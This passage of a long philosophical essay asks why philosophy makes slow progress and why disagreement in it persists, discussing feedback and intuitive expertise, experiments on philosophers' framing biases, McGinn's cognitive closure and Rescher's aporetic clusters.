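A lack of feedback is different from a lack of evidence. Mathematicians had no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries, but those who worked on it had solved many other problems and found out whether their solutions were correct, and colleagues could show them where a failed proof went wrong. Their judgement was well trained even though they lacked the answer. By contrast, a doctor who refers patients to a hospital and never hears the diagnosis may make the same mistake for thirty years,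 even though the evidence exists.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman became known for experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree when they compared their evidence, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that intuitive judgement becomes reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and people must have the chance to learn these cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

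Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, and a player who makes a bad move soon loses a piece or the game. Masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, during which they learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

The weather is less regular than chess, but forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on only fifty of them, the forecaster learns that 70 per cent was too high. Forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professions show this kind of *fractionated expertise*, meaning that people are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and often can't tell where their skill ends.

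Kahneman and Klein do not discuss philosophy, but one can apply their conditions to judgements about whether a premise is true. Perhaps the premises that seem obvious to a careful philosopher usually are true, in which case philosophy would be regular enough to meet the first condition. But a philosopher who has been 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred controversial premises cannot count how many were true. Philosophy therefore fails the second condition, which makes it hard to tell whether it meets the first. Philip Tetlock, by contrast, could show that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers, because he could wait fifteen years and see what happened.

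Philosophers might answer that they reflect for years and do not rely on quick intuitions. But reflection has to start from premises, and philosophers often accept these because they seem true.

Confidence in one's judgment can't replace feedback on whether it is right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, reports similar confidence among philosophers, the vast majority of whom believed that philosophical training and experience contribute to moral expertise. They may be right, but their belief is weak evidence for it.

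### Experiments on professional philosophers

Experimenters can test whether irrelevant details affect philosophers' moral judgements, and whether philosophers are less affected than other people, even though nobody can score these judgements against a list of correct answers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used two versions of the trolley problem, among other cases. In Switch, the case from the PhilPapers survey, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, killing one person instead of five. In Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing a heavy man in front of the trolley. People who read Push first usually judge it bad, and then judge Switch about as bad. People who read Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push. So the order affects how many people judge the two cases alike.

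A second experiment, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides trolley cases, it used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some respondents read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", although the numbers were equivalent.

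| Experiment | Group | Result in first condition | Result in second condition | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: share rating Switch and Push alike | | *Switch first* | *Push first* | |
| | Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 |
| | Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 |
| | Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 |
| | Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 2015: share choosing the gamble | | *"Saved"* | *"Die"* | |
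| | Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 |
| | Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, so the philosophers were about as easy to influence as everyone else. If the philosophers who read each wording were otherwise alike, at least 47 per cent of them would have answered the disease problem differently had they read the other wording.

The philosophers in the 2015 experiment also had several opportunities to do better. Half the respondents were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the trolley cases alike (39 per cent did, compared with 54 per cent of the others). But the order of the cases affected their ratings just as much. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely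 bad), the whole sample's average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

Philosophers who already knew the cases did no better, nor did those who said they had stable opinions or expertise on these problems. When Switch came second, the share who rated the two trolley cases alike rose from 26 to 56 per cent among specialists in ethics and from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that their expertise helped.

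The evidence about general principles is less consistent. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. He suggests that philosophers use their skill to find principles that justify judgements they have already made. The effect did not appear in the 2015 experiment, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. However, that experiment differed from the first in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison.

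Some critics doubt that the experiments caught philosophers making mistakes. On average both disease programmes save 200 people, so someone who thinks them equally good could let the wording decide without making an error. People may also read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have mattered just as much in the second such problem people read, but it mattered less. The order effect on Switch is harder to explain away, because respondents rated how bad an action was rather than choosing between equally good options.

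Regina Rini objected that the 2012 experiment gave philosophers a different task from the one it gave other people, because the philosophers already knew the cases. *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”* replies that her objection rests on empirical claims she gives no evidence for. The 2015 results also count against her objection, since philosophers who did not know the cases were about as easy to influence as those who did.

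*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) provides the best contrary evidence. This preregistered study tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve of making the noise when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The philosophers showed no significant effect. However, they were still susceptible to the wording of a problem like the one about the disease, and their advantage over laypeople across all five biases was not statistically significant. When Schwitzgebel asked about the shark case, Wiegmann conceded that the result would not be significant after a correction for testing several effects at once, though he would bet that the effect is real.

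*Moral Intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich 2013) reported that philosophers tend to judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Horvath and Wiegmann also found little sign of this bias. So philosophers may resist some biases, but the experiments provide no evidence that training improves their judgment in general.

We would expect this if philosophers got no feedback on such judgements. A person can meet a case for the first time only once, so they never find out what they would have thought if they had seen a different case before it. But the experiments did not vary how much feedback people received, so we cannot conclude from them that the lack of feedback is the cause. Biases of this kind also occur outside philosophy. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, how many subjects certain experiments would need.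 The statisticians' intuitive answers were wrong, although they knew the relevant rules. They could have calculated the right number instead of guessing, but philosophers have no way to calculate whether it is wrong to push the man.

### What criticism can teach

Philosophers find out about some of their mistakes, often in public. An author who infers from "everything has a cause" that a single thing causes everything will hear from a referee that this doesn't follow, and will have to withdraw the inference. A counterexample can refute a general claim during a seminar, and a formal model can show that claims which seemed to conflict are consistent. Hostile critics are especially useful because they look for errors that the author would rather not find.

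This feedback is quick and often clear, so we would expect philosophers to become good at spotting errors in arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite two studies that suggest they are. Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than the other groups she tested, including schoolteachers. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did better on simple sums with tempting wrong answers. In one such sum, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

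Neither result proves that philosophical training produced the skill, since people who reason well may be more likely to study philosophy. In another study, undergraduates who had taken a forty-hour course in formal logic did no better on a standard test of reasoning.

Criticism teaches philosophers much less about which premises are true. An author who learns that some claims conflict can still choose which to give up, as physicalists do with the zombie argument. A counterexample singles out one claim, but only for someone who trusts the judgement about the case, and in ethics, judgements of this kind changed with the order in which cases were presented. When a referee simply finds a premise implausible, the author learns only what the referee thinks. A career of such reports would train a philosopher to predict which premises colleagues will accept rather than to choose true ones.

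Feedback could also make philosophers' judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Philosophy teachers could similarly pass their judgements on to students and then take the students' agreement as confirmation.

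The philosopher Michael Otsuka suspects that something like this happened with a variant of Switch in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the five survive only if the trolley hits the one person. Moral philosophers widely accept diverting the trolley here too, but they first encountered this case alongside Switch. When Otsuka taught a case like Push first and then a looping case, most of the students who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either. This was a show of hands in one lecture, so it is weak evidence. A preliminary search by Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no strong relationship between the order in which published papers present the cases and the conclusions they reach.

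Philosophers therefore seem to be expert in only some parts of their work, which is called fractionated expertise. They can learn from criticism to find invalid steps, hidden assumptions and contradictions, but not to recognise which of several consistent sets of premises is true.

### Slow progress and lasting disagreement

Poor feedback is a good explanation of slow progress. If philosophers don't get better at choosing premises, each generation will argue more skilfully than the last but won't be much more likely to start from true ones. In mathematics and the sciences, researchers can practise on questions with known answers and apply the judgement they acquire to open ones. Philosophers have fewer such questions to practise on, partly because questions that get solved tend to become part of other fields. For example, once psychologists could test theories of learning by experiment, the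 results mainly improved the judgement of psychologists.

Poor feedback alone does not explain disagreement, because people without feedback may all make the same mistake. Between half and nine-tenths of students, depending on the university, get the price of the ball wrong. The wording of the disease problem pushed philosophers in the same direction, and physicians agreed for centuries that bleeding was good for fevers. Something else, such as temperament, teachers or the cases they happened to meet first, must give philosophers different starting points. Feedback would bring them closer together, as it does with two forecasters who begin with different ideas about tomorrow's rain. Without it, their differences can last a whole career and pass to their students.

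So poor feedback helps to explain why disagreements persist, but not how they begin. This explanation meets the first half of the contrast test, since mathematicians and scientists get more feedback than philosophers do. It does less well on the second half, because it cannot fully explain why it is so hard to agree on a way to check answers to questions about free will or the mind.

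## Are the questions beyond human minds?

Philosophers have no agreed way to check answers about free will or the mind. One possible reason is that humans cannot grasp the answers. Russell suspected this was true of some questions. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) developed the idea into a general theory of why philosophy is so hard.

The theory depends on the idea of *cognitive closure*. A kind of mind is closed to a fact if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand the fact, whatever its effort or evidence. Dogs, for example, are closed to facts about electrons. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) describe three requirements for closure. First, the obstacle must be in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because any other creature in our position would share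 it. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, which excludes a shortage of time or money. Third, it must be complete, so that we could never produce a true theory of the matter.

### Problems and mysteries

McGinn starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries. A problem is a question that a given kind of creature can in principle answer, while a mystery concerns equally ordinary facts but is beyond the creature's mental equipment. The same question can therefore be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. McGinn imagines, for example, beings who find our philosophy easy but struggle with simple mechanics.

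He suggests that many philosophical questions are mysteries for us, a view he calls *transcendental naturalism*. According to this view, the questions are about real things that belong to nature, but the answers are beyond us. This limit is natural too, because human reason is an evolved organ, and nobody expects an organ to do everything.

In one of McGinn's examples, some intelligent creatures understand gaps between objects but cannot conceive of empty space inside a solid object. They notice that they can squeeze some objects into a smaller space, and wonder how this is possible. We easily understand the answer, which is that the objects consist of atoms with space between them. The creatures cannot think of it, so squeezing seems to them a profound puzzle, and they may start to suspect a miracle. He thinks we make the same mistake when we attribute the depth of a philosophical question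 to its subject matter, because this kind of depth depends on who is asking.

Unlike disciplinary speciation, this theory might explain why some questions left philosophy and others stayed. McGinn thinks the questions that left were those that suited human faculties, and that "science" is our name for such questions. By itself, this only relabels the difference. To explain it, we need an account of what makes a question suit our faculties that doesn't rely on our having answered it.

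### Elements and rules

McGinn's answer is the *CALM conjecture*, short for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". He suggests that we understand something by breaking it into simple elements and finding the rules by which they combine and change. Physicists do this with particles, linguists with words and geometers with lines and planes. Once we know how water molecules move and attract one another, for example, we can see why water flows. McGinn thinks this style of thought may come from our awareness of objects in space. He admits that he has no theory of human reason comparable to linguists' theories of grammar.

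McGinn's main case is consciousness. Brain activity somehow produces subjective experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. But a pain does not seem to consist of nerve impulses in the way that a wave consists of water. We can explain a complicated brain function by combining simpler ones, but combining any number of nerve impulses does not show us why there should be pain. McGinn is sure that some natural principle connects the brain with consciousness, because the two go together too regularly for coincidence. He concludes that human minds cannot conceive of this principle.

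McGinn also argues that introspection tells us very little about our own experiences. We can look at a chair from several sides, move closer and touch it, but we can examine a pain only by feeling it. He compares this to studying a chair with our eyes permanently fixed two inches from one of its arms. If consciousness has a hidden side that connects it with the brain, introspection is unlikely to reveal that side. He offers the same explanation for our difficulties with the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. A free choice, for instance, does not seem to be just the combined effect of earlier states and events.

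McGinn even suggests that our genes already contain a solution to the mind–body problem, since they carry instructions that reliably produce conscious brains. But instructions can work without explaining why they work. A bread recipe does not have to include the fact that yeast gives off carbon dioxide. McGinn concedes in a note that genes might specify only the proteins, and that consciousness would still follow. His suggestion is useful mainly because it shows that he thinks the missing knowledge could be ordinary biological information in a form that conscious reason cannot read.

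### True theories that make no sense to us

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. In one sense, people understand something if they have a theory that represents it correctly. In the other, they understand a theory if they can grasp it intuitively. Either kind is possible without the other. Someone can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly, although it misrepresents the solar system. People might also be able to state a true theory without ever being able to make intuitive sense of it. Vlerick and Boudry call this inability *psychological closure*.

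McGinn needs to show that we cannot represent the answer, but some critics argue that his evidence is only about how bewildered we are. He says that the head spins, that no explanatory model suggests itself and that strange theories start to look tempting. At most, this shows that the true theory would baffle us if we had it.

Some of McGinn's own remarks support the objection. He admits that Newton's force of gravity does not fit the CALM pattern, because we cannot understand it as a rearrangement of parts, and he says much the same of quantum physics. Newton found gravity unacceptably mysterious. Yet physicists formulated both theories, tested them and came to rely on them. So humans can arrive at a theory that does not fit the pattern.

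McGinn has a possible answer, because he distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Physicists had a good theory of gravity that contained a puzzling element, but he says we cannot even formulate such a theory of consciousness. This fairly describes the present situation, but nobody had a theory of gravity before Newton either. To show that the situation is permanent, McGinn would need a reason why nobody could ever propose the right theory, and the CALM conjecture does not provide one if physicists have already gone beyond it.

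However, psychological closure could cause lasting disagreement even if no fact is out of reach. Suppose somebody has already published the true theory of consciousness, but it strikes almost everybody as absurd. Physicists put up with the strangeness of gravity because Newton's theory correctly predicted the movements of the planets. Philosophers would have no such reason to put up with this theory, so it would remain one opinion among several. Physicalism may be in this position. The usual objection, which McGinn shares, is that it seems to leave out the essence of consciousness. But a true theory that we could not intuitively grasp would probably seem that way too.

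### Separate mental faculties

McGinn also bases his case on the idea that the mind is *modular*, made up of specialised systems with their own built-in rules. The standard example is the system that lets small children pick up the grammar of their language. McGinn thinks that our everyday understanding of other people comes from another such system. Children learn to talk about pain, belief and choice without much effort, but adults struggle greatly when they reflect on these concepts. This doesn't surprise him, because he thinks a different part of the mind does the reflecting, and that part may be unable to explain the concepts.

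Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, objects that this argument would make physics and linguistics mysteries too. On the modular view, we also have built-in systems for language and for the behaviour of physical objects, so by the same argument we could never get beyond the concepts those systems supply. But physicists and linguists replaced the everyday concepts with new ones, and McGinn accepts that they succeeded. He therefore needs a relevant difference between these subjects and the mind. He cannot say that the mind is a special kind of thing, because as a transcendental naturalist he denies that.

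McGinn could answer that the difference comes from our access, since we have five senses for studying physical objects and only introspection for studying experience. This would be a fact about us rather than about the mind's place in nature, so it is consistent with his theory. But Pérez also argues that physicists have concepts, such as energy and spin, that they did not form by analogy with anything they could perceive in space. If physicists can form concepts that go beyond perception, we may be able to form concepts of the mind that go beyond introspection, though this does not show that anybody will.

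Modularity does not entail closure, even on McGinn's own definitions. He distinguishes closure from *bias*, which makes a subject hard for one part of the mind, though another part may still manage it. His example is someone who learns a language unsuited to the human language faculty by slowly working out its rules, as a scientist would. Bias would be enough to explain slow progress in philosophy, and would still allow eventual success. McGinn leans towards closure, but he admits that bias does not entail it.

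McGinn also relies on the long record of failure. Pérez replies that past failures do not prove that a question has no accessible answer, and that science has answered some traditional philosophical questions, such as what matter consists of. McGinn argues that if philosophers were still having the same disputes in a million years, once every science was settled, closure would seem the obvious explanation. He expects this to happen, so he thinks we should accept that explanation now. But anyone who doubts closure will also doubt the prediction, and Comte was wrong about the stars despite being just as confident.

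### How clever would we have to be?

Van Inwagen also thinks the answers are probably beyond us, but his argument does not require a theory of how the mind works. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he asks us to pretend that IQ tests measure the abilities that matter in metaphysics. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly could not solve the problems of metaphysics, and a species with an average of 160 would have a better chance than we do. He asks why the IQ needed to solve them should be 90 or 95, just below our own average, rather than 130, 170 or 250.

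In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers reconstructs the argument that philosophical questions are beyond human minds. According to this argument, philosophers have made so little progress that human ability is probably not far above the level needed to answer the questions. It would be a coincidence if our ability were only just at that level, so it is probably below it.

Neither philosopher gives figures, but a simple model shows how the argument works. It divides the possible levels into ten equally likely bands. Humans can reach the lowest five, though the fifth only just. If the answers lay in any of the lowest four, philosophers should have found them by now, so slow progress rules those bands out. The last column of the table shows the effect of giving extra weight to the fifth band.

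| Level needed to answer the questions | Weight at the start | Weight after slow progress | Same, with band 5 counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands 1 to 4 (easily within reach) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Band 5 (just within reach) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Bands 6 to 10 (above us) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability that the level is above us | 50% | 83% | 50% |

If the fifth band is no more likely than any other, the odds are five to one that the questions are beyond us. Chalmers replies that it need not be a coincidence if we are just at the necessary level. We are already at that level for a huge range of questions in mathematics and science, which people can answer only with great effort over a long time. There may be a threshold of intelligence at which a very wide range of questions gradually comes within reach, and human beings may be at it. If this makes the fifth band five times as likely as any other,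 the odds are even.

One could object that the scientific record is a misleading guide to which questions we can answer. If the questions we can answer tend to become science, scientific questions will naturally be within our reach. Hilbert's list avoids most of this problem, since he chose his questions in advance. Those that mathematicians have since solved were hard for us but not too hard, which is what Chalmers's reply requires. But Hilbert's questions are mathematical, and there has been much less progress on Russell's philosophical ones.

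The result also depends on the length of the scale, and nobody knows how long it should be. If there were fifteen bands above us instead of five, the odds would be fifteen to one, and the fifth band would need fifteen times the normal weight to make them even.

It may also be wrong to rule out the four lowest bands completely. Philosophers could have made slow progress on fairly easy questions because they lacked feedback or an agreed check. If there were a one in four chance of this, the four lowest bands would keep a combined weight of 1, and the odds that the questions are beyond us would fall from 5:1 to 5:2, even without Chalmers's adjustment.

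McGinn's theory does not fit very well with a single scale of intelligence. If human reason can use only one form of explanation, a cleverer mind of the same kind would just use that form faster. On van Inwagen's view, more of the same ability would eventually be enough. One might then expect the most gifted philosophers, who are far above the human average, to agree more than the rest. Chalmers's impression is that they disagree about as much, which suggests that ability slightly above the average is not enough, though a much higher level might be.

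Chalmers thinks we have no strong reason to favour either answer. If the questions are too hard for us, we might still answer them by enhancing our minds or by building more intelligent ones. If they are not too hard, we may need new methods and perhaps one or two conceptual revolutions.

### Evolution and abstract mathematics

Some people support closure with an argument from evolution. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators and get on with one another, and understanding the nature of free will did not help them leave more descendants. So natural selection did not favour philosophical ability. McGinn thinks the main advantage of reason was flexibility, because animals that can change their beliefs cope better when their surroundings change. But an animal that can change its beliefs easily may still be unable to form some kinds of true belief. In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure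 Generalized*, McGinn adds that mental abilities use energy, so evolution tends to provide only those that an animal needs.

Chalmers points out that the same argument seems to apply to abstract mathematics and highly theoretical science. Evolution did not select for the ability to prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, but mathematicians have proved it, so a lack of selection is not enough to make a subject inaccessible.

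The usual explanation is that such achievements are by-products of a general ability to reason, which people could use for other purposes once it had evolved. McGinn accepts that this happens but thinks by-products have limits. If a creature's reason had evolved only to help it find its way around underground tunnels, we would not expect it to understand the lives of birds. He can see roughly how physics might have grown out of our everyday awareness of objects in space, but he sees no comparable route from everyday thinking to a theory of consciousness.

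Mathematics is a good test of this reply. Geometry is obviously connected with finding one's way around, but infinite sets are not. McGinn says that set theory also fits the CALM pattern, because mathematicians build complicated sets from simple elements by definite rules. That may be true, but if this is enough of a connection, by-products can take us very far from the tasks for which reason evolved, and we cannot predict their limits. McGinn seems to accept this in the later essay, where he says that one has to consider such areas of knowledge case by case.

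Some philosophical subjects are closer than set theory to the concerns of our ancestors, who had to work out what other people wanted, whether someone had hurt them on purpose and whom to blame. McGinn would reply that evolution equipped us to use concepts like intention and blame, not to explain them. But evolution did not equip us to explain grammar either, and linguists have made a good deal of progress on it.

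We can use tools to get around some of the limits that evolution has set. McGinn compares our failure in philosophy to our inability to fly unaided or to keep ten thousand items in short-term memory. But we fly in aircraft and write down what we can't remember. He could answer that engineers could design aircraft because they understood what a wing has to do, whereas we don't know what a tool for solving the mind–body problem would have to do. That difference is real, but the evolutionary argument then adds little, because only the CALM conjecture is meant to explain why philosophy in particular should be closed to us.

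### Why philosophers are not simply baffled

Even if closure is real, it does not by itself explain disagreement. If all human beings lack the ability to answer a question, we might expect them all to be baffled. Before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians agreed that the question was open. But in the 2009 survey, more than 80 per cent of the philosophers who responded took a side on the mind–body problem. Some were only leaning towards an answer, but others have defended theirs confidently for decades.

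McGinn thinks opposed theories arise because people who face a mystery tend to respond in one of four ways, which he abbreviates as DIME. They *domesticate* the mystery by identifying it with something familiar, as materialists do when they say that pain is just a state of the brain. They declare it *irreducible*, a basic fact with no explanation. They appeal to *magic*, such as an immaterial soul. Or they *eliminate* it by denying that it exists. According to McGinn, people who respond in any of these ways mistake a limit of their minds for a fact about the world. Similarly, some of the creatures who could not conceive of gaps inside objects might deny that objects really shrink when squeezed, while others might call the shrinking a miracle.

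This is a good answer to the claim that if we all lacked the ability to solve a problem, we would all simply be baffled by it. Closure could explain why all the available theories are unsatisfactory, and so why none is generally accepted. But it does not explain why one philosopher becomes a materialist and another a dualist, since both have the same limitation. McGinn says that philosophers commonly move from one response to the next as the faults of each become apparent. If that were all that happened, we would expect many philosophers to waver and admit ignorance. As with the explanation from poor feedback, something else has to give people different starting points. We also need a reason why they do not suspend judgement, and the lack of feedback may be part of it.

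McGinn is also recommending a fifth response to the mind–body problem, transcendental naturalism, which has so far added to the disagreement. Pérez regards it as one more philosophical answer, in competition with the other four.

The CALM conjecture still has an advantage over most other explanations, because it identifies what might be special about the questions that remain in philosophy. We can test its prediction that people disagree where explanation by elements and rules fails. Consciousness and the interpretation of quantum mechanics fit this prediction, but gravity does not. Newton's theory did not explain gravity by elements and rules, yet physicists agreed on it because they could check its predictions.

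McGinn does not apply his theory to ethical and political questions, which he classes as "issues", meaning questions that no scientific theory could settle. Yet the PhilPapers surveys found even less agreement on normative ethics than on the mind. Something other than closure must explain the disagreement in ethics, and it may also contribute to disagreement about the mind.

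## Is disagreement built into the questions themselves?

McGinn thought that a different kind of mind might find our philosophical questions easy. Other philosophers think the disagreement comes from the questions themselves, so people who reasoned perfectly and knew every scientific fact could still divide into the same camps.

### Claims that cannot all be true

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher worked out a detailed account of this kind in *The Strife of Systems* (1985). He thought that philosophical problems typically take the form of an *aporetic cluster*, a set of claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. The problem of free will has this form:

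1. Earlier causes determine everything that happens.
2. If earlier causes determine an act, the act is not free.
3. Some acts are free.

Each claim has some support, but any two of them rule out the third. Scientists have had great success looking for causes. If causes from before my birth settled what I would do today, it is hard to see how I could have done anything else. And we treat people as free whenever we thank or blame them.

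Of the eight combinations of claims we could accept, from none to all three, only the full set is inconsistent. Three of the other seven give up just one claim, and each of these is a well-known position.

| Claim given up | Position | What its defenders have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Libertarianism | Earlier causes do not settle everything people do |
| 2 | Compatibilism | An act can be free even if causes from before the person's birth settled it |
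| 3 | Denial of free will | Nobody has ever acted freely, however carefully they deliberated |

In *The Nature of Apories*, Rescher (2009) considers giving up all the claims in a cluster, but he thinks this would leave too many questions unanswered. He recommends giving up the weakest claim instead, but philosophers disagree about which claim is weakest.

Giving up a claim also causes difficulties elsewhere. Two reasons for believing in free will are that people are usually responsible for what they do, and that they are responsible only for what they do freely. In *Interpreting Philosophy* (2007), Rescher points out that anyone who denies free will must also reject one of these reasons. The denial and the two reasons therefore form a new inconsistent cluster.

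Philosophers therefore often prefer to amend a claim by drawing a distinction. A compatibilist can distinguish causing an act from forcing it, and replace claim 2 with the claim that *forced* acts are not free. This keeps part of claim 2's appeal but invites new objections. If a hypnotist secretly alters someone's desires, that person is not forced to act in any ordinary sense, yet does not seem free either. In a review of Rescher's *Philosophical Dialectics*, Hetherington worries that as distinctions multiply, philosophers will establish smaller and smaller truths, until few people care about the answers.

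In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers suggests that many debates about free will are partly verbal, because the two sides use the same words in different senses. But he thinks a substantive dispute often remains after both sides clarify their terms, and he finds it quite implausible that the mind–body problem is merely verbal.

New evidence can refute a claim in a cluster without ending the dispute. According to the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events are random, so claim 1 is false as it stands. Few people think this vindicates libertarianism, because a random event in the brain does not look like a free choice. The cluster can be revised to include randomness, and its claims still conflict: everything that happens is either determined or partly random, no act of either kind is free, and some acts are free.

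But aporetic clusters also arise outside philosophy. Rescher gives the example of a stick that looks bent but feels straight, although we normally trust both sight and touch. If the stick is standing in water, everyone who knows some optics rejects the evidence of sight, because light bends as it leaves the water. Astronomers faced a cluster when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and agreed on a way out once they found Neptune. To pass the contrast test, Rescher has to explain why philosophers do not agree on a way out.

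### What philosophers value in a theory

His explanation is that philosophers have different *cognitive values*, the qualities a person looks for in a theory, such as simplicity, explanatory power and closeness to common sense. In *On Nicholas Rescher's Orientational Pluralism in Metaphilosophy*, Gurba (2018) examines an earlier statement of the theory, Rescher's essay *Philosophical Disagreement* (1978). Rescher held there that no ranking of these values is uniquely correct, but that once someone adopts a ranking, only one solution to a problem is adequate by that ranking.

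An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose three philosophers agree on how to score each position on free will, from 0 to 10, for its fit with science, its match with common sense and its simplicity. They disagree only about how much each quality matters. The last three columns give each position's weighted average for each philosopher.

| Position | Science | Common sense | Simplicity | Weights 20/70/10% | Weights 50/40/10% | Weights 30/10/60% |
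|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism | 3 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Compatibilism | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Denial of free will | 8 | 1 | 9 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

The philosopher who cares most about common sense becomes a libertarian about free will, the one who cares most about simplicity denies free will, and the third becomes a compatibilist. None of them has made a mistake, and they would still reach these conclusions if they were much cleverer.

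This is why Rescher thinks lasting disagreement can be rational. Sextus advised people to suspend judgement when the arguments on both sides are equally strong. Rescher answers that they are not equally strong for any particular person, because everyone judges them by some set of values. A philosopher who finds compatibilism best by their own standards has a reason to accept it, even if they know other standards favour other views. Ribeiro (2011), in *Philosophy and Disagreement*, finds no response of this kind satisfactory, and argues that the hardest cases of disagreement put the rationality of philosophical debate in doubt.

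Gurba objects that if Rescher is right, debate between philosophical schools is either futile or non-rational persuasion. This is too strong, because even people with different values can agree to reject a position that does worse than some rival on every count, and an argument can show that a position fits science less well than its defenders believed. But Gurba is right about the case in the table, where the philosophers already agree on every score and can only argue about the weights, which Rescher gives no neutral way to choose.

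The comparison with science creates a more serious problem. Rescher says that scientists reach agreement because they generally share their cognitive values. But Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, pointed out that scientists who all value accuracy, simplicity and scope may still prefer different theories because they weigh these values differently. Their disputes usually end when new evidence makes one theory so much more successful that it ranks first under any reasonable weighting. In the table, such evidence would raise one position's scores until it came top in each of the last three columns. If this is right, differences in values cause lasting disagreement only where no such evidence is available, so Rescher's explanation depends on philosophers' lack of an agreed check.

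*The Strife of Systems* also suggests why philosophy has so many clusters. Rescher argues that our everyday concepts depend on facts that normally go together, and that philosophers cannot abandon these concepts. Take the concept of a person, for example. We usually recognise someone as the same person because they have the same body and the same memories. Philosophers imagine a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy on Mars, with all your memories. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 36 per cent of respondents thought you would survive this, 31 per cent thought you would die, and the rest gave another answer.

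Physicists can replace a concept that fails in unusual cases. For instance, they divided the everyday idea of heaviness into mass, which is the same on the moon, and weight, which is not. But someone who wants to know whether they would survive the machine does not want a replacement for the idea of survival. This difference between philosophy and science helps with the second half of the contrast test because it identifies a feature of particular questions. It applies better to questions about persons, freedom and knowledge than to questions about whether numbers exist.

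Rescher's theory is itself a piece of philosophy, so by his own standards it is correct only relative to certain values. He can accept this without contradicting himself, but it leaves a critic with other values free to reject the theory. Lewin, who uses Rescher as one example, argues more generally in *Dissent and Unity in Metaphilosophy* (2026) that what people say about philosophy depends on the philosophical views they already hold.

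A survey could test part of Rescher's theory. Philosophers would rank the qualities they want in a philosophical theory, then give their views on free will and other big questions. If people with the same ranking disagreed about as much as everybody else, differences in values would not be the main cause of disagreement. The survey might also show that philosophers disagree about how well each position does on a given quality. For example, compatibilists and libertarians often both claim that common sense supports their view, and at least some of those claims must be mistaken. Better evidence about what people ordinarily believe could then reduce the disagreement, contrary to what Rescher's theory suggests.

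### The view from inside and the view from outside

Dietrich attributes the lack of progress he sees in philosophy to points of view rather than values. He starts from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), a book about how to combine a person's view from inside their own life with an objective view of the world that includes that person.

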